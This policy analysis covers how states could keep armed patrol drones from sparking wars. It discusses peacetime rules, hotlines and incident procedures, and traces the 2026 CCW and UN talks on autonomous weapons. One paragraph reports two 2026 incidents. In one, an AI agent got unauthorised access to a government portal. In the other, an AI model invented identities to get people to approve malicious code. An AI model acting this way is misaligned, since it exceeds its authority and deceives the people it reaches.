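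| 14:02 | The link fails at 9 km. The drone keeps flying towards the ship while it tries to reconnect. The captain orders the crew to lock a targeting radar on it. | The link fails. After 30 seconds the drone broadcasts the lost-control signal and turns for home. |
| 14:03 | At 6 km, the captain shoots the drone down. The second drone's software detects an attack on the patrol and fires a missile at the ship. | The crew see the drone join the published route. They keep watching it but do not point weapons at it. |
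| 14:04 | The missile hits. The operators ashore know only that they have lost contact with one drone and that another has fired. | The drone is flying away. An operator radios the ship to confirm that the link has failed. |

The fault is the same in both versions, but under the rules the captain has an explanation for the drone's behaviour, and the drone stays farther away. If the captain panicked and shot down the first drone anyway, the second could not fire until someone at the command post approved it. The dispute would then be over a destroyed drone rather than dead sailors, and the two governments could begin by calling each other.

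The captain still can't be certain that the drone is harmless, because an enemy could send the lost-control signal to get an armed drone close to the ship. A state that did this would lose the signal's protection for its other drones, because every captain would start shooting at drones that sent it. That should discourage the trick in peacetime, but a state about to start a war might think one surprise attack was worth losing that protection. The rules should therefore let a ship defend itself against any drone that comes too close, whatever it is broadcasting. If that distance were two kilometres, a drone that turned towards the ship from five kilometres away would give the crew one minute to react.

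### Would rules invite probing?

A rival that knows a drone will not fire first can crowd it, blind its cameras or try to push it into the sea, whether to drive it away or to study its response. A navy might therefore conclude that it is safer to leave rivals unsure whether its drones will fire first.

Uncertainty has not prevented such behaviour so far. The Russian pilots harassed the Reaper over the Black Sea even though there was no published rule on how it would respond. Publishing a peacetime rule can also make some probing less useful. If a rival already knows that a jammed drone will fly home along a certain route, it learns little by jamming one and watching it leave.

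A rival that wants to remove the drones is a harder problem than one that wants to study them. Suppose the owner's drones cost $5 million each and the rival destroys four a year. The $20 million loss is small compared with the cost of a sea battle, but if the rival faces no consequences, it may attack crewed patrol boats next. The owner needs a response that doesn't require the drones to fire. It could publish video of the incident, as the United States did after the Black Sea collision, or send a crewed ship to escort the next patrol. It could also give notice that it is suspending the rule in that area and require the rival to stay farther away.

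Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce, "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively." That would discourage attacks on drones, but it would require automatic return fire, which a false alarm could trigger. In peacetime, a better announcement would promise a response without saying that the drone itself will respond. The state would keep its right to retaliate, and its rival would know that a person will decide. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because the rival may bet that the person will do nothing. A state that depends on drones to hold a disputed reef might reject this version for that reason, but one that uses them mainly to watch a strait would lose much less, since it can replace a lost drone within days.

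## Hotlines and the handling of incidents

Suppose an armed patrol drone fires a missile at a foreign destroyer without orders. The state that owns the drone may have only a few hours to convince the other government that nobody ordered the attack. A denial alone won't be enough, so the state has to add something that an attacker would be reluctant to offer or find hard to fake. The message also has to reach someone who can hold back retaliation.

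### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Two days later Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic telegram. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August.

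The hotline carried text between teleprinters, although films usually show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated. Using text meant that no interpreter could mishear a leader, and it gave the recipient time to think before replying. Text has another advantage now that software can imitate a president's voice. The two sides encrypted their messages with reels of random tape, which each delivered to the other through its embassy. Nobody can break this encryption as long as the operators never reuse a tape, and neither side had to show the other its own cipher machines.

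Operators tested the line every hour, so no fault could go unnoticed for long. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain on the even hours, and the Soviets sent Chekhov and other Russian writers on the odd ones.

The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet leaders might have thought they were going to bomb Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt's president. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Soviet leaders had some way to check whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said.

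A fast hotline did not make an explanation credible when the other side knew it was false. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Carter said on television that the explanation was false.

### Agreeing in advance what to report

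In the 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear accidents, each country promised to maintain safeguards against unauthorised use of its weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war, and the owner of the weapon had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it. Both sides promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, and to announce tests in which missiles would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country.

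The duty to report an incident is more useful when the owner must also try to disarm or destroy the weapon, because the rival may be able to see whether the owner is doing so. In October 1986 an explosion and fire near Bermuda crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Within about a day Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan that there was no danger of an accidental launch or a nuclear explosion. American aircrews could see the submarine damaged and smoking on the surface, which fitted his account.

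In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. The senators who first promoted the idea, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had hoped for centres where officers would help defuse crises. The governments settled for two offices that exchange routine notices around the clock, mostly about missile launches and treaty inspections. This routine use has helped the link survive bad relations. In November 2024, in the third year of its war in Ukraine, Russia used the link to warn the United States about 30 minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

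A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice to the Russian radar crew, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

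### Watching the same screens in 1999

The United States and Russia worried that their missile-warning computers might fail when the date changed to 2000. A blank screen or a false alarm in Moscow could have looked like the start of an attack. The Pentagon therefore opened a temporary centre at an air base in Colorado Springs, where about 20 Russian officers sat beside Americans in late December 1999 and early January 2000. The Russians watched data from American warning sensors and had a direct line to their own command. Russia sent the officers even though it had broken off most military contacts earlier that year over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

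The date change caused no false alarm, though American sensors detected several short-range missiles that Russian forces fired at Chechnya over New Year.

The centre offered the Russians better evidence than a phone call could. If a Russian radar had shown missiles coming from North Dakota, their officers in Colorado could have told Moscow that the American sensors showed nothing. But the United States controlled the feed and could have removed a launch from it. To hide an attack that way, though, it would have had to fake the data in front of trained Russian officers while Russia's own radars were running.

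In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, partly because the two sides could not agree on who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for damage. Two navies could copy the earlier temporary centre at little cost by exchanging a few officers during a large drone exercise. Each side would reveal to the other how well its radar tracks small aircraft, so it would probably want to show a less detailed picture than its own crews have.

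### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence one since 2008, but Chinese officials have often not answered American calls during crises. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton apologised publicly and tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in the Chinese government. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

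Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A Chinese drone commander who knew within minutes that a shot was unauthorised might therefore be unable to tell the Americans.

The Belgrade bombing shows how a detailed explanation can fail. In June 1999 an American envoy told Chinese officials that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had picked the wrong building, using old maps and databases that put the embassy elsewhere. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. China's government still called the explanation unconvincing, and many Chinese could not believe that armed forces with such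 accurate bombs would make so crude a mistake. A state that has persuaded its rivals that its drones are excellent would have the same trouble convincing them that a strike was a mistake.

The day before the balloon was shot down, China's foreign ministry said that winds had blown a civilian weather airship off course. The United States recovered the wreck and said that it carried equipment for intercepting communications. American officials later acknowledged that the wind might have pushed it off its planned route. So China may have told the truth about the route and lied about the purpose, and because of the lie few Americans believed either claim. A state explaining why its drone strayed should be just as careful in explaining why it was flying.

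### India's missile and Russia's drones

The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan on 9 March 2022 flew for about seven minutes. The two armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations, but India did not use it. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and on 11 March India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. According to Bloomberg, the Indian air force had meanwhile shut down its missile systems to prevent another launch. The shutdown would have been useful evidence of an accident if Pakistan had heard about it at once.

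Pakistan called India's explanation simplistic and asked why India had not informed it immediately, whether the missile could destroy itself, and whether the armed forces had really been in control of it. India offered no technical proof. In 2024 the Indian air force told a Delhi court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached, a detail that could have helped if India had shared it two years earlier. The United States said in the first week that it had no indication of anything but an accident. Pakistan never accepted India's account but did not retaliate, perhaps because a single unarmed missile that hit nothing of value made little sense as an attack.

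On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours, during a large attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot down at least three. The next day Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered consultations, but it produced no flight data. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had thrown the drones off course. Poland's top general confirmed that Belarus had warned Poland during the night that drones were coming.

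The physical evidence was ambiguous. Many of the drones were cheap decoys without warheads, which suggests Russia did not mean to destroy much, but decoys are also a good way to test an enemy's air defences. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. Russia could have supported its account by releasing the routes it had programmed into the drones, if those routes stayed inside Ukraine.

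AI agents that were not weapons caused comparable trouble in 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. It also mentions an incident, made public in August, in which an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington was attacking it. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing would have seen an American system breaking in and would have had to work out whether anyone had sent it.

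### The US-China channel of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too, which gives them a reason to report as little as possible.

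In early September, an American and a Chinese expert who had taken part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed safeguards for military AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the term for different levels of autonomy.

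Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. AsiaOne reports that a government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because an official could send it at once without admitting anything or guessing at a cause. Neither government had endorsed the proposals when the two presidents met later that month.

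US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, leaving chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Xi's visit that week, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel in nearly identical terms (quoted in ChinaTechNews).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
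|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

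Neither text defines an incident or mentions weapons, so it is unclear whether the channel covers military systems. Lonergan describes the American proposal as a way to report AI-related national security incidents, which could include a stray armed drone. But Bessent has described warnings about serious incidents involving each side's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That sounds more like a laboratory accident. EconoTimes adds that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

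China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Finance and trade officials would have to ask their armed forces whether anyone had ordered a drone to fire, which would take time. Choosing whom to call is also awkward, because China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject.

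The Chinese and US armed forces are holding separate talks. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Neither side's summary mentions AI. In mid-November disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

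It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue due by November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. At the meeting on 19 November Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a dialogue session, the incident channel or the memorandum. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. A navy with drones near Taiwan should assume for now that the incident channel will not help it.

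### What to do in the first hours and after

Two governments with drones over the same strait could agree on a procedure before anything goes wrong. It might have six steps:

1. Within 15 minutes, the owner's duty officer sends a first message, even though nobody knows the cause yet. It identifies the drone and gives its position. If the drone is still flying, the message also gives the rival permission to shoot it down. A government that wanted the attack to succeed would be reluctant to warn the target or sacrifice the drone. If the missile has already hit and the drone has crashed, the message proves much less.
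2. Within an hour, the owner disconnects the firing circuits of all drones with the same software and pulls them out of the strait. The rival can watch them leave on radar. An attacker planning a second strike would lose the means to carry it out, but one that wanted a single strike would lose little. An honest owner takes a risk too, because the strait is unguarded until crewed ships or unarmed drones arrive.
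3. Within six hours, the owner sends the drone's flight track and the log of every command it received. The rival compares the track with its own radar, and both files with the sealed records that the owner deposited earlier. An attacker would have had to forge the log in advance. But a log with no order to fire does not rule out an attack that someone programmed before take-off, so the owner should include the drone's stored settings as well.
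4. Within three days, specialists from both sides examine the wreck and read its memory together. They might find a broken switch, or signs of a takeover by a third party. The owner risks exposing secrets, so the two sides should agree beforehand which parts stay closed.
5. Within 30 days, a joint inquiry questions the operators and reports on the cause. An attacker would have to coach its officers and keep their stories consistent with the physical evidence. An honest government may also dislike having foreigners question its officers, and a refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.
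6. The owner pays compensation at a rate fixed in advance, whatever the cause turns out to be. A rich state could afford to pay for one deliberate attack, so a single payment is poor evidence of innocence. If the rate doubles with each incident, repeated attacks become expensive.

The first message might read like this:

> At 14:03 drone 17 of our strait patrol fired one missile at your destroyer. Our command post sent no arming signal. We do not know the cause. Drone 17 is still flying and has not responded to a recall order. Its position is attached. It is at 900 metres, heading 210 degrees at 50 metres a second. You may shoot it down, and we will not treat that as an attack. At 14:06 we ordered our other 39 drones to disconnect their firing circuits and leave the strait. We will write again at 14:30, whether or not we know more.

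The message includes no guess about the cause, because a guess may be wrong, as India's was. Both governments should approve the wording in advance so that a junior officer can fill in the blanks at any hour without waiting for a minister.

A state that recovers a rival's crashed drone may have reasons to hide what it finds. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government insisted that the aircraft had been spying. Soviet divers secretly recovered the flight recorders within weeks, but the public learned of this only in 1992. Their data instead supported the explanation that the crew had set the autopilot wrongly and never noticed. A drone should therefore transmit its log while it flies, so that its owner still has a copy if the rival keeps the wreck.

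Illustrative numbers show how much these steps can reassure a rival. Suppose the rival initially thinks an accident and a disguised attack are equally likely. Suppose also that an honest owner would pull its drones out of the strait 90 per cent of the time and an attacker 30 per cent. If the drones leave, the odds of an accident rise to three to one. If an honest owner could produce logs that match the rival's radar 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent, matching logs would raise the odds to 24 to one, or 96 per cent. If the owner withdraws the drones but can't or won't produce matching logs, the probability of an accident falls to 40 per cent, below the initial 50 per cent. These figures assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which a well-prepared attacker would try to prevent.

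### How repeated excuses lose value

The rival will also remember how often it has heard the same explanation. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner is running a campaign of disguised attacks, at an average of two a year. Otherwise, it assumes, unauthorised shots are as rare as the owner claims. After one or more incidents in a year, the rival should put the probability of a campaign at about:

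| Incidents in a year | Owner claimed one accident in 10 years | Owner claimed one accident in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 22% |
| 2 | 38% | 98% |
| 3 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

An owner that made only modest claims about its control can explain one accident fairly easily and perhaps a second, but one that promised a single accident in a century has almost no chance of explaining two. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the owner is honest but overestimated its control. After two incidents, that may well be the best explanation, and it would give the rival less reason to retaliate but no more reason to trust the drones.

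Incidents with a shared cause should count as one. If jamming did push 20 drones into Poland on the same night, that was a single accident. But a few days later a drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace, and on 19 September three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, though Russia denied it. Each new incursion made it harder to believe that the first had been a mistake.

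An honest owner can break this pattern by keeping its drones out of the strait after the first accident until joint tests show the fault is gone, though it may lose months of patrols. If it sends the drones back within a week and one fires again, the rival will have good reason to treat the second shot as deliberate.

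## What states will agree to at the UN and elsewhere

A government could use a UN treaty, a bilateral agreement, a declaration signed by many governments, or its own defence ministry's rules to promise a rival that it will keep its armed drones inside a strait.

| Forum | Who is bound | Can a rival check? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW instrument | The states that join, if the instrument is binding at all | Nothing proposed so far would allow it | 2028, then probably two or three years to take effect |
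| General Assembly | Nobody by a resolution, and only the states that join by a treaty | Only if the treaty allows it and the rival joins | Weeks for a resolution, a year or more for a treaty |
| Bilateral deal | The two states | As much as both accept | Seven months from first talks to signature for the 1972 naval agreement |
| Political declaration | Nobody legally | No | Months |
| National policy | The state's own forces | It can read whatever the state publishes | Days, and the state can withdraw it as quickly |

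The CCW has received the most attention, partly because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The CCW's expert group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its chair said, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the formal date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which could be used to draft an agreement but is not binding. France reminded the other delegations that "this text is not a treaty", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

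Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. The December 2025 draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that the new wording is looser. It might include a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, even if the battery could fire without that data, whereas the old wording would have excluded the station. In a network where different sensors find the target from one minute to the next, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The chair said that the two phrases mean the same thing. If Sari is right, two states could disagree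 about how many autonomous weapons one of them has, even if both had counted every drone.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
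- ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures cover most of what a rival would want to know about a patrol drone, but they include no numbers. The "and/or" also leaves a large gap, because a drone that nobody can recall would satisfy the deactivation clause if it switched itself off after six hours. The draft does not mention takeover at all, although under the group's 2019 guiding principles, states should consider protection against hacking and false data.

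The December draft asked states to evaluate a weapon, including through realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what it can do. The July 2026 draft went further. It called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments and for weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, according to *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. On 3 September the chair softened a related paragraph, reasoning that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon. The adopted version requires only that a weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood".

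### What states deleted

The text lost several other provisions between December and September.

| Subject | Earlier draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law in general (December) | Narrowed to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing weapons (December) | Removed |
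| Ethics | States should give ethical considerations due regard (December) | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall not make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law (December) | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Targets | Military objects only (December) | A restriction to objects that are military by nature was gone by July |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required (July) | Removed |

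Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists most of the September deletions, though not the deactivation clause, and says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The *Washington Post* gave a similar account, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. American and Russian representatives proposed many changes over about 15 hours, according to InternetUA's *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Post*'s report. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

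The evidence that the United States and Russia weakened the text is fairly strong. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and the *Post*'s sources were anonymous, but Austria complained on the record about "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute. It is less clear which country asked for each deletion.

The chair explained why he deleted a paragraph saying that states "shall" refrain from making or transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have, so he left the subject for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

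The refusal of the United States and Russia to promise predictable weapons is weak evidence that they cannot control theirs. The chair noted that some delegations objected to words like "predictable" because they are not agreed terms in the law of war and states interpret them differently. Even a government with excellent drones might refuse a standard that a foreign court could later define. The loss of "traceability" matters more to rivals, because a commitment to it would have given them grounds to ask for a weapon's records after an incident.

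### Why the text gives rivals nothing to check

Under the December draft, each state checks only itself. Its lawyers review the weapon, its engineers test it, and it investigates possible violations through its own "internal mechanisms". The only exchange the draft provides for between states is about how they conduct legal reviews, and this is voluntary and allows for national security and commercial secrecy. The draft does not mention inspections, notices, shared test results or incident reports to other governments, and none of the later changes that the chair or Human Rights Watch described added any.

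Türkiye stated its understanding that the final report does not require states to share source code or training data. According to a United Nations transcript, it also said that references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person authorised earlier. The chair agreed to put the statement on record, and no other delegation asked to speak.

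Türkiye's statement is one state's interpretation and does not bind the others. It also ruled out something the drafts had never called for. But a government that cited the report to demand to inspect a neighbour's software would have to explain why nobody objected to the statement at the time.

A rival could use radar to check whether a drone stayed within its permitted area, but only if it knew the area's boundaries, and the text does not require states to publish them. A shared text does give diplomats a common vocabulary for questions such as how many engagements a drone may carry out by itself, but the state that owns the drone would have no duty to answer.

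The group's main purpose was to protect civilians and soldiers in war, rather than to reassure rivals. The law of armed conflict hardly applies to two patrols that meet in peacetime before anyone has fired, so narrowing the text to that law made it less relevant to the encounters that worry rivals most.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year. In a report completed on 6 November, researchers at the German parliament judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia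 opposed it (Bundestag, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026).

At the midpoint of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state could block one. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority gave way in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half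 past three they were gone from the text.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but the instrument may carry no legal obligations. It could be a protocol, a set of guidelines or a mixture. Even a protocol would take time to apply. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers took effect in July 1998, almost three years after states adopted it. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in 2031, and only for the states that joined.

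### What each side wants

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said human control is important, but each state should choose its own "specific forms and methods". A rival would learn from this that Russia claims to have control, but not what the control consists of.

The United States has long argued that existing law is enough. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it wrote that the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Rivals want something close to that too, but the paper left each state to decide how to achieve it.

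China said in September that it supports "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and wants a "mutually acceptable" mandate. That wording could mean either a treaty or more discussion. China's proposal would ban only a narrow category of "unacceptable" weapons.

European governments differ mainly over pace. Austria wants a protocol that draws the line "between the acceptable and the unacceptable" and says more discussion will not settle anything. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September the minimum it needed to move forward, and France said it could accept that draft. Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and wanted a mandate with "broad support". Because the CCW works by consensus, seeking broad support there gives reluctant states a good deal of influence.

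The ICRC wants to add to the text a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon reaches it. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

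A rival would have good reason to welcome the restriction on targets, since a drone that attacks only warships is less likely to start a crisis by sinking a fishing boat. But neither addition provides for inspections, so even if the ICRC had got everything it asked for in August, a rival would still have had to take the owner's word that its drones would not attack fishing boats.

### Voting in the General Assembly

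The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a text. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. An earlier General Assembly resolution, 80/57, mentions the danger that such weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and cause escalation. That danger is closer to what a rival fears than anything in the CCW's December draft. But these resolutions are recommendations, and a state that votes for one takes on no legal duty.

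The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 Canada invited them to write a ban, and they signed it 14 months later.

Moving quickly meant leaving out the states that mattered most to some of the members. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it, mainly because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put its neighbours in the same position. It could still help two members that are rivals, and it could include inspections if they wanted them. Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*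 that consensus in the CCW lets individual great powers block decisions. They cannot block a text negotiated outside the CCW, though they can ignore it.

### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the final version, published that November, governments should test military AI throughout its life and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The final version left out an early draft's provision for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

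The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Its members met in 2024 and set up working groups, including one on "assurance", by which they meant a government's confidence in its own systems. The declaration has no expiry date, but US support for such texts has since weakened, as a separate series of summits on military AI shows.

The Netherlands hosted the first of these summits, known as REAIM, in The Hague in 2023. China endorsed the joint statement there but not the "Blueprint for Action" that more than 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul the next year, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, "Pathways to Action". Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United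 States and China did not.

The Spanish document affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages testing and clear chains of command. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security. A rival could use that clause to ask questions, but the weapons' owner could decline to answer on security grounds. The declining number of signatures may also be informative. If a government refuses to sign a document that would barely constrain it, it probably objects to the whole approach or wants to keep its options open. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these applies to the United States.

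Declarations also cover more than the CCW talks do, including AI that recommends targets to a human officer. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the two discussions. The connection matters to a rival because a drone with a human pilot may still attack a target that a computer on shore selected.

### Rules a state makes for itself

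US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons binds the Pentagon now, which no international text does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the 2023 version within 90 days. The department had not published a new version by the end of September, so the 2023 text was still the public rule, but rivals had been told it would change.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, aims to put the newest commercial AI models into service within 30 days of their public release, and it demands that suppliers allow "any lawful use". It creates a board that can waive internal requirements that slow adoption, and it states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy does not repeal the directive, but if a drone's targeting software changed every month, a rival's tests of it would be out of date within weeks.

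A state can make a national promise quickly and without anyone's consent, which helps when rivals won't negotiate, but those rivals may not believe it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Former Soviet scientists later said that many of them had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The United States had kept its promise but had given the Soviets no regular way to confirm it.

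### What two rivals could agree on by themselves

Two states can agree on specific limits that a group of 128 never would. In 1991, India and Pakistan agreed that their combat aircraft would not fly within ten kilometres of each other's airspace. The agreement did not stop them from bombing each other in 2019 and 2025, but it gave both air forces a precise peacetime limit that radar operators can monitor. Neither the CCW drafts nor the declarations specify a distance, because no single distance would suit both the Baltic Sea and the Himalayas.

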